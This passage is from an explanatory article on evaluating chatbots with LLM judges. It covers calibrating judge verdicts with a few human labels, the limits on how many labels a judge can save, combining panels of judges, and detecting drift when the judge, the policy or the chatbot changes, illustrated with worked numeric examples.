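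Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with a random calibration sample and plenty of data, PPI has a lower variance than the 1978 correction unless the judge is perfect. For pass-or-fail verdicts, they also show that the best-tuned PPI++ is as precise as any method can be. It is nearly equivalent to a simple calculation in which the coach finds the share of good replies among those the judge passed and among those it failed, then adds the two shares, weighted by how often the judge passes and fails replies.

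The judge's verdicts are available before anyone grades, so the coach can pick 50 replies the judge passed and 50 it failed. If the coach passes 47 of the first 50 and 21 of the second 50, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.42 = 84%. This sample contains 32 bad replies, whereas a random sample of 100 would contain about 17. The same grades also give a specificity of (0.2 × 0.58) / (0.2 × 0.58 + 0.8 × 0.06) = 71%, but that figure is rough because it depends on only three bad replies among the judge's passes.

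The table compares the results of each method with 100 labels, when the judge has $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$ and the true pass rate is 83.3%.

| Method | Replies that people grade | 95% interval, points either way |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | 50 good, 50 bad | 12.1 |
| Correction | Random | 10.9 |
| Human grades alone | Random | 7.3 |
| PPI | Random | 7.2 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | Random | 6.1 |
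| Lookup | 50 that the judge passed, 50 that it failed | 6.0 |

Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They used 10% of the votes as labels, or 41 to 49 per pair. The correction's 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, too wide to be useful. PPI's were 35 to 44 points wide and PPI++'s were 27 to 30. By the standard formula, the human votes alone would have given intervals about 24 to 26 points wide, so the judges may not have helped. For three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, $q_0 + q_1$ was only 1.14, when random guessing would give 1.

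### When the old labels come from a different mix

The correction's one real advantage is that the pass rate in the calibration set doesn't have to match that of the replies being tested. Suppose the coach graded 100 replies when 83.3% were good, and a new version of the chatbot is good only 60% of the time. If the judge's error rates stay the same, it passes 66% of the new replies. With the old labels, the correction gives the right answer, (0.66 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 60%. PPI adds the old adjustment of 3.3 points and gives 69%. PPI++ gives about 76% because it relies more heavily on the old human grades.

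The correction also fails if the judge's error rates change. A new version of the chatbot might make subtler mistakes that the judge misses more often, and the old value of $q_0$ would then be too high. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the error rates separately for groups such as short and long replies, but each group then needs its own labels. For an important release, labeling a fresh random sample and using PPI++ is safer than applying the correction with old labels.

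### How many labels a judge can save

With the best weight and unlimited judged replies, PPI++ reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction $\rho^2$, the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the person's. In the running example $\rho^2$ is 0.31, so 69 labels with the judge give as precise an estimate as 100 without it.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that no other unbiased method does better when people grade a random sample and each verdict is pass or fail. They also prove that $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with people no more often than the chatbot succeeds, so such a judge can't cut the number of labels needed by more than half.

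Suppose a chatbot fails on 5% of replies and the judge is wrong on 6%. Even if the judge catches every failure, 6 of every 11 replies it marks as bad are good, and using it saves at most 43% of the labels. For the kettle shop, where 1% of replies are bad, a judge that catches 80% of them and wrongly marks 2% of good replies as bad saves only 22%.

The limit loosens when the judge is better than the chatbot. If the judge makes half as many mistakes, the labels could in principle be as useful as four times as many. The coach may be in this position, since checking whether a reply asks for the card's interest rate is much easier than giving good advice about debt. A company is probably not in this position if it is testing a chatbot built on the strongest model available, on questions that are hard to grade.

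A judge can agree with people on most replies and still give the wrong average or save few labels. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 85% agreement can give a pass rate that is off by 15 points in either direction. The judge in the earlier table agreed with the person on 72% of replies and got the average exactly right, but its $\rho^2$ is under 0.02, so it would save almost no labels.

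In Dorner and colleagues' tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, using a model as the judge reduced the number of labels needed by less than half, except when much stronger models judged Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts made the reduction larger, but it was still less than half when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

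Measured savings on chatbot replies have been smaller still. In *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025) used control variates, an older name for what amounts to PPI++, to estimate how often people prefer one chatbot to another. The table shows the average share of human votes that each judge saved.

| Judge | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
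| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| GRM-2B | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| GRM-2B, fine-tuned | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| Skywork-8B | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork-8B, fine-tuned | 24.8% | 12.6% |

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the last model of each pair on human votes about other chatbots and tested it on a chatbot it hadn't seen. Fine-tuning roughly tripled Skywork's saving on Chatbot Arena, but there were 33,000 votes in total, far more than a new product would have. These judges are also old, but the error rates Chen and colleagues measured for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 imply similar savings, from about 2% to 22%.

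People's preferences are noisy, which lowers every judge's correlation with them. If a consistent expert labelled the replies using a clear rubric, the judge might save more labels. The coach can check this with a small labelled sample, because Zhou and colleagues found that the correlation on such a sample predicts the saving well.

### Comparing the judge with several annotators

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for whether an LLM judge may replace a human annotator, which accuracy and correlation do not determine. The test needs at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 examples. It checks whether the LLM's labels are at least as good as a typical annotator's, allowing for the LLM's lower cost. The related score is the probability that the LLM's label is as good as or better than a randomly chosen annotator's,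 for instance because it is closer to the majority view.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six LLMs passed with at least one of four prompt styles. This standard is generous because a developer who tries many combinations of model and prompt on the same examples will sometimes find one that passes by luck. The test is also easier to pass when the annotators are careless or disagree a lot. A hospital with several doctors could use the test as it stands, but the coach works alone and would need the variant that compares the judge with a single expert.

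Another way to save labels is to choose the calibration replies more cleverly. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, do this for judges that give scores, where the aim is to estimate the judge's correlation with people:

1. The judge and several other LLMs score every reply.
2. A program calculates the average correlation between the judge and the other LLMs.
3. The program draws 20 random subsets of the size that people can afford to label.
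4. It keeps the subset whose correlation is closest to the one for the full set.
5. People label that subset, and the developer calculates the judge's correlation with them.

The idea is that a subset typical of how the judge compares with other LLMs will probably also be typical of how it compares with people. Unell and colleagues tested this with five judges on 15 sets of human scores, using 5 to 50 labels. The average error was 18.7% lower than with random subsets, and the method needed 32.5% fewer labels to reach the same error. For one medical dataset, they estimate it would save 25 labels, or about $1,042 if an expert spends five minutes on each and charges $500 an hour.

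However, the method gave a more accurate estimate than a random subset in only 53.8% of single trials. It helps on average, but a team that evaluates one judge once is only slightly more likely to benefit than not. With 50 labels, the method had almost no advantage in single trials.

### Several judges and very few labels

A developer with several judges has to decide whether to use labels to find the best one or to learn how to combine them. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) argues for keeping them all. Each judge's vote gets a weight of about $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$, where $a$ is its accuracy on the labelled examples. A judge with 80% accuracy gets a weight of 1.39, and one that only guesses gets 0. A judge that is right 30% of the time gets −0.85, so its vote counts in reverse and is as useful as a vote from a judge with 70% accuracy. A final step, also fitted to the labels, turns the combined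 score into a probability.

In theory, an extra judge can't hurt if its accuracy is known. Li found that keeping all the judges gave better probabilities than keeping the five most accurate ones on all four benchmarks, even with few labels. But the published results are hard to believe. On JudgeBench, the average loss after the final step was 0.016, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 98%. That step only rescales one number, and before it the same panel had picked the correct answer only 74% of the time. A quirk in the data could explain this. For example, if the correct reply was usually coded the same way, the final step could have learned to favor that code regardless of the votes. Before the final step, the three most accurate judges picked the correct answer 80% of the time, more often than the full panel.

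The developer should combine the votes in a simple way. Seven pass-or-fail judges can produce 128 patterns of votes, so with 100 labels, a table with a separate estimate for each pattern would have less than one label per pattern. A weighted sum needs only eight numbers. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) compared the two approaches in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, using four benchmarks and five different numbers of labels for each. The simple methods had a lower error in 16 of the 20 cases, though the difference was statistically clear in only 11. The table did better in an artificial test where the right answer depended on a combination of six judges' votes, once there were enough labels to fill it.

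Eight labels can expose a broken prompt, but an accuracy estimate based on so few depends mostly on the developer's prior assumptions. Li's method starts each judge with one imaginary right verdict and one imaginary wrong one. If a judge then gets 7 of 8 labelled replies right, its estimated accuracy is 8/10, or 80%. A developer who trusted the judge more might start with 18 right and 2 wrong, which would give 89%. A sceptic who started with 12 right and 8 wrong would get 68%. After 64 labels, with 56 right, the trusting developer's estimate would be 88% and the sceptic's 81%.

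### Screening judges without labels

A developer with no labels can still compare judges with one another. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of checks to run before experts grade anything. The developer first drops any criterion that a rubric can't define, then looks for missing or constant scores. Next, the developer compares each candidate judge with commercial ones and tests whether it favors replies from models in its own family. The last check is whether the choice of chatbot depends on which judge is used.

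DeShong and colleagues tried this on an AI coach for dental hygiene students, with five judges and seven criteria. The checks revealed that some of one model's replies had been cut off, and that one commercial judge was reporting invented facts that no other judge had noticed. On six of the seven criteria, two judges small enough to run locally agreed with the commercial judges about as well as the commercial judges agreed with each other. But the rule keeps a judge unless the data show a clear difference, so a judge can pass more easily when the test is small. No expert has graded the replies, and DeShong and colleagues acknowledge that the judges could agree and still be wrong.

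Even without labels, disagreement between judges puts a minimum on their average error rate. If two pass-or-fail judges disagree on 30% of replies, one of them is wrong each time, so their average error rate must be at least 15%. Agreement doesn't show that judges are right. Three judges might all pass "I'm sorry, but I can't give financial advice", which would be correct for the bank and wrong for the coach. Their verdicts are the same in both cases, so no calculation from those verdicts can show whether the judges are right.

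The formula that estimated the accuracy of Google's labelling rules from their agreement doesn't get around this, because it assumes independent mistakes. Suppose 20% of the coach's replies are polite refusals that should fail, and three judges pass them all. On the other 80%, each judge is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Any two of them agree on

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times (0.9^2 + 0.1^2) = 0.856$$

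of the replies. The formula turns this into an accuracy of 92%, but the true figure is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. Ten graded refusals would be enough to reveal the problem. Screening is therefore worth doing to remove faulty judges before an expert spends time on them, but it can't approve the ones that remain.

### Dividing labels between training and checking

The coach can choose any replies to label for training, such as those on which the judge is uncertain. Labels for checking the evaluator should come from a random sample, or from groups of known size such as the judge's passes and fails. A set of hard cases would make the evaluator look worse than it is on ordinary replies, and PPI would no longer give the right pass rate.

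Each time the coach uses labels to make a choice, those labels become less reliable as a check. If 20 versions of a rubric all have a true accuracy of 85%, the best can easily score above 90% on 50 replies by luck. Zhu and colleagues therefore count three separate uses of labels when setting up a panel: proposing which judges to include, fitting how their votes are combined, and choosing among the finished candidates. They tested the final choice on a further set of labels. A coach with 100 labels has too few to split into so many groups and should limit the number of options being compared instead.

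With fewer than about 100 labels, it is probably best not to train anything. The coach could use 30 to revise the rubric and keep 70 random ones to check the evaluator. With 300, a reasonable split is 200 for fitting a small head to the judge's scores and 100 for checking. More training labels often add little at this stage. For example, Microsoft's head for news summaries did almost as well with a fifth of its labels. In the running example, going from 100 to 200 checking labels narrows the PPI++ interval from 6.1 points to 4.3.

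Cross-validation lets researchers use the same labels for both training and testing. Alibaba's researchers did this by testing a model on each group of replies after training it on the others. The method works for a head that trains in a minute, but not for a rubric that the coach has revised after reading all the replies.

The coach should first grade the randomly chosen replies reserved for checking. If the prompted judge already does well enough on them, there is no need to train an evaluator, and the remaining labels can be used to check the judge more precisely.

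## When do the labels go out of date?

A judge that passes its check suits the chatbot, users and policy at the time of the check. Any of these can change later, and so can the judge, leaving the team short of labels again. Researchers call these changes drift. How much of the old work the team can keep depends on what changed.

| Change | Human labels that stay valid | What the team must redo |
|---|---|---|
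| The chatbot makes new kinds of error | All verdicts on old replies | Labels on new replies, for checking the judge and perhaps retraining it |
| Users ask about new subjects | Verdicts on the old subjects | Labels on the new subjects |
| The policy changes | Verdicts that the new rule doesn't affect | Verdicts that it does affect |
| A new model replaces the judge | All | The judge's verdicts, its error rates and anything fitted to its scores |

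### Better chatbots and new subjects

A judge trained on an old chatbot's replies may not recognize a new one's mistakes. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using questions with known answers. They sorted nine models into a weaker group, which solved 17–26% of a set of hard mathematics problems, and a stronger, generally newer group, which solved 42–50%. They then trained judges on pairs of replies, one right and one wrong, from one group or the other.

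On the mathematics problems, every judge trained on the weaker group's replies was less accurate on the stronger group's. Judges trained on the stronger group's replies did better on the same test, so the drop can't be due only to strong models' mistakes being harder to spot. These judges also did fairly well on the weaker group's replies. Old labels were still useful, since training on old replies and then on new ones gave a better balance than training on either alone.

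The judges also did worse on questions that weren't in their training data, even when the same models wrote the replies. If the kettle shop starts selling insurance, its labels on delivery questions stay correct, but it needs new labels for insurance questions.

Sometimes only the mix of subjects changes. Suppose 95% of the shop's delivery replies are good but only 70% of its refund replies are. If refunds rise from 20% to 50% of conversations after Christmas, the overall pass rate falls from 90% to 82.5%, although the chatbot is no worse at either subject. The shop can calculate the new rate from its old labels.

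### A new policy

When the shop extends its refund window from seven days to fourteen, a reply that promises the money within ten days changes from a fail to a pass. A reply about delivery times isn't affected. If reviewers recorded a separate verdict for each criterion, they only have to regrade refund timing. If 120 of 1,000 labelled replies mention refund timing, regrading takes four hours instead of 33. If reviewers recorded only an overall pass or fail, they also have to check whether each failed reply had some other fault.

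Automatic monitoring may miss a policy change because the conversations look the same as before. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review, found only two sources that monitored changes in the relationship between inputs and correct outcomes. Most monitored changes in the inputs or predictions.

### A new judge

Replacing the judge doesn't invalidate the human labels, so Alibaba could reuse its 700 labels when it changed BoRP's underlying model. But the team has to run the new judge on the labelled replies and recalculate the error rates it uses to correct its pass rate.

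A newer or larger judge isn't necessarily better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. The study also included two other models. The table shows accuracy for the smallest and largest Qwen3 and for the best judge in the study.

| Dataset | Examples | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge |
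|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% | 90.0% (GLM-5.1) |
| PandaLM | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% | 85.7% (MiniMax-M2.7) |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% | 74.2% (mimo-v2-pro) |
| Judge's Verdict | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% | 68.0% (GLM-5.1) |

The researchers ran 18 tests comparing neighbouring versions. After they corrected for the number of tests, the only clear gains came from the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, on LLMBar (46.3% to 61.7%) and Chatbot Arena. Neighbouring MiniMax releases never differed by more than 2.2 points on the datasets of paired replies. The tests could have missed small gains, especially on LLMBar. Two judges that are each right on 80% of replies could still disagree on as many as 40%, so equal accuracy doesn't make them interchangeable.

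In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals to see how the scores changed. They found a different problem for each model.

| Upgrade | What changed | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Scores rose by about a third of a standard deviation | Adjust the new scores |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Stricter on weak proposals, more lenient on strong ones | Rescore the old items, or keep the old judge |
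| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 93% of proposals got the same score | Don't use the new judge |

The new Mistral still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so someone reading a few of them might not have noticed the fault. It also scored code reviews normally, so a developer has to test a new judge on the kind of text it will grade. Zhang and Yang suggest about 200 calls on a varied set of examples before switching. For Qwen, adjusting the scores could correct most of the average shift but removed less than 8% of the variation in how far individual scores moved.

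### Telling a changed judge from a changed chatbot

Suppose the old judge passed 80% of the kettle shop's replies in March, and a new judge passes 74% in April. The chatbot may look worse, but the shop can check by having the new judge score the March replies as well. If it passes 73% of them, the fall splits into two parts:

$$74 - 80 = (74 - 73) + (73 - 80) = 1 - 7$$

The first bracket compares different replies scored by the same judge, so the 1-point rise comes from the chatbot or its users. The second compares different judges' scores for the same replies, so the 7-point fall comes from the new judge being stricter. If the old judge is still available, it can score the April replies too. If its answer is clearly different, the judges disagree about the chatbot's new behavior, and people should label some of those replies.

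Rerunning the same judge on the same answers can change some verdicts. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, ran GPT-4.1 twice with the same settings on the same pairs of answers to 500 prompts. The overall score moved by about one point, but the result changed on 21.2% of the prompts. The shop should therefore run the old judge twice before attributing every changed verdict to the new one.

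A provider may also update a model without telling anyone. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) guards against this with anchors, a fixed set of human-labelled replies that the current judge keeps rescoring. The chatbot can't affect these old replies, so if their scores move, the judge has changed.

To limit false alarms, the method starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the gap between the judge and the human labels has changed. It raises an alarm if the stake reaches 100. If nothing has changed, the bets break even on average, and the stake has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. Li monitored five qualities for changes in either direction, which takes ten separate stakes, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts.

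In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, which moved average scores by at most 7 points out of 100. With 200 anchors and one rescored after every five new replies, the method detected the change in all 60 runs, typically about 500 replies after it happened. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 replies, it detected the change in only four. On a second dataset, of summaries, it detected the change in 50 of 60 runs with the larger set. A common alternative, a significance test repeated after every observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs with no change.

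When the judge has changed, the method can't show whether the chatbot got worse too. The anchors also need regrading if the policy changes.

### Failure rates that change over time

Prediction-powered inference, which corrects a judge's average with a few human labels, can also monitor a chatbot continuously. In the version by Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, people label one answer at each step and an LLM labels 15 more. The system raises an alarm when

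$$L_t > U_0 + \varepsilon$$

$L_t$ is a lower bound on the average failure rate since launch, $U_0$ is an upper bound on the original failure rate, and $\varepsilon$ is the rise the developer will tolerate. The bounds stay valid when the developer checks them at every step.

The researchers tested this on a small model answering benchmark questions, and made the questions harder from step 200. The true average failure rate crossed the limit at step 280. With human labels alone, the alarm came at step 530. Adding 7,500 LLM labels brought it forward to about step 500, which saved only about 30 human labels. A better LLM helped somewhat. With an improved version of the method, the alarm came at step 450 when GPT-4.1 supplied the labels and at step 509 when a 3-billion-parameter model did.

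Averaging since launch also makes the alarm slow for an established chatbot. If the failure rate jumps from 5% to 15% after a year and the limit is 10%, the average takes another year to reach the limit. Restarting the average regularly would catch sudden changes sooner.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to get more from each batch of labels. It jointly estimates the failure rate, the judge's catch rate and the judge's false-alarm rate, and keeps the last two within plausible ranges. For example, if the judge caught 16 of 20 labelled failures, the method only considers catch rates between about 67% and 87%.

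On a test with unsafe replies, this lowered the mean squared error by about 9% compared with existing methods, as much as roughly 10% more labels would. Grouping replies by the judge's confidence lowered the error by more than 30% when labels were scarce. The researchers didn't test drift, and the method assumes that the judge's error rates are constant within each batch. Ranges from an old batch could therefore make the estimate less accurate. By their formula, when 5% of replies fail, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate biases the estimate 19 times as much as an equal error in the catch rate.

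### Recalibrating the scores

A judge that has become stricter or more lenient may only need its scores converted. Subasic and his co-authors at Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, do this with streaming quantile matching, which updates the conversion as each human label arrives (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*). The conversion is

$$g(j) = F_H^{-1}(F_J(j))$$

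where $F_J(j)$ is the share of labelled replies to which the judge gave a score of $j$ or less, and $F_H$ is the same for people's scores. Suppose the judge gave 45% of the replies a 4 or less, and people gave 45% a 3 or less. A 4 from the judge then becomes a 3.

The researchers tested 17 methods with four judges on five datasets, all scored from 1 to 5. Streaming quantile matching ranked first overall. It cut the median error from about 0.77 points to 0.53, though giving the judge labelled examples cut it slightly further, to 0.52. Stopping after 100 or 200 labels worked better than using rules meant to detect when the conversion had settled. With 200 labels, the error was typically within 5–6% of the lowest error in the same run.

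Quantile matching can't make the judge better at telling good replies from bad ones, because it never reverses the order of two scores. A judge that scored at random could end up with the same spread of scores as people and still be useless. Quantile matching would therefore suit the Qwen upgrade better than the Gemma or Mistral ones. The study didn't test changes over time. After a change of judge, the developer should restart the counts, because the old judge's scores would distort the new conversion. The developer can reuse the same human labels.

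### A weekly check

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes Netflix's routine for keeping a judge up to date. The judges check short texts explaining why a film or series might appeal to a viewer. Every week, at least three people rate each of about 300 texts, with extra weight on new titles, and the majority verdict counts as correct. An alert goes off if a judge scores more than two standard deviations below the average rater.

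No alert went off in the five-week trial, so the retraining that an alert would trigger has never run on the live service. The limit depends heavily on the raters. If three raters match the majority on 94%, 92% and 90% of texts, the limit is 88%. If one careless rater brings the figures to 95%, 92% and 80%, the limit drops to 73%. The reviewers did find problems that hardly affect agreement, such as comparisons between comedy specials with similar tags but very different cultural settings. When such a problem recurs, Netflix revises the guidelines for raters and judges together.

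The budgeting coach could run a smaller version. Suppose the judge agreed with the coach on 90% of replies at the start. Each week the coach grades 50 random replies without seeing the judge's verdicts, which takes about 100 minutes. The table shows how many disagreements should raise an alarm if the coach accepts a false-alarm risk of about 1% per check. It also shows how far agreement must fall for the check to detect the drop four times out of five.

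| Replies in the check | Disagreements that raise an alarm | Fall it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| One week (50) | 11 | 90% to 74% |
| Four weeks (200) | 31 | 90% to 82.5% |
| Twelve weeks (600) | 78 | 90% to 86% |

Checking every four weeks is a reasonable compromise. With 13 checks a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 12%. Testing every week at the usual 5% level would raise it to 93%. But the starting figure has to be accurate. If agreement was really 87% all along, about one in six of the four-week checks would raise a false alarm.

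Overall agreement can also stay high when the judge misses more bad replies. If 17% of replies are bad and the judge goes from catching 70% of them to catching 40%, agreement falls by only 5 points, and the four-week check would miss that drop more than half the time. The coach should also count the bad replies that the judge passed. In this example, about 10 in 200 replies would be normal, and 18 or more should raise an alarm.

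The coach should relabel straight away after a known change of policy. After an alarm with no obvious cause, these steps narrow it down:

1. Have the judge rescore a fixed set of labelled replies. If its verdicts have changed more than they do between two ordinary runs, the judge has changed. The coach can keep the human labels and adjust or replace the judge.
2. Regrade 20 old replies without looking at the earlier verdicts. If several verdicts change, the coach's own standard has moved. The coach should update the rubric and regrade the replies it affects.
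3. If neither has changed, the chatbot or its users probably have. The coach should label about 100 recent replies at random to measure the judge's new error rates, then label more of whichever kind causes the most disagreements.
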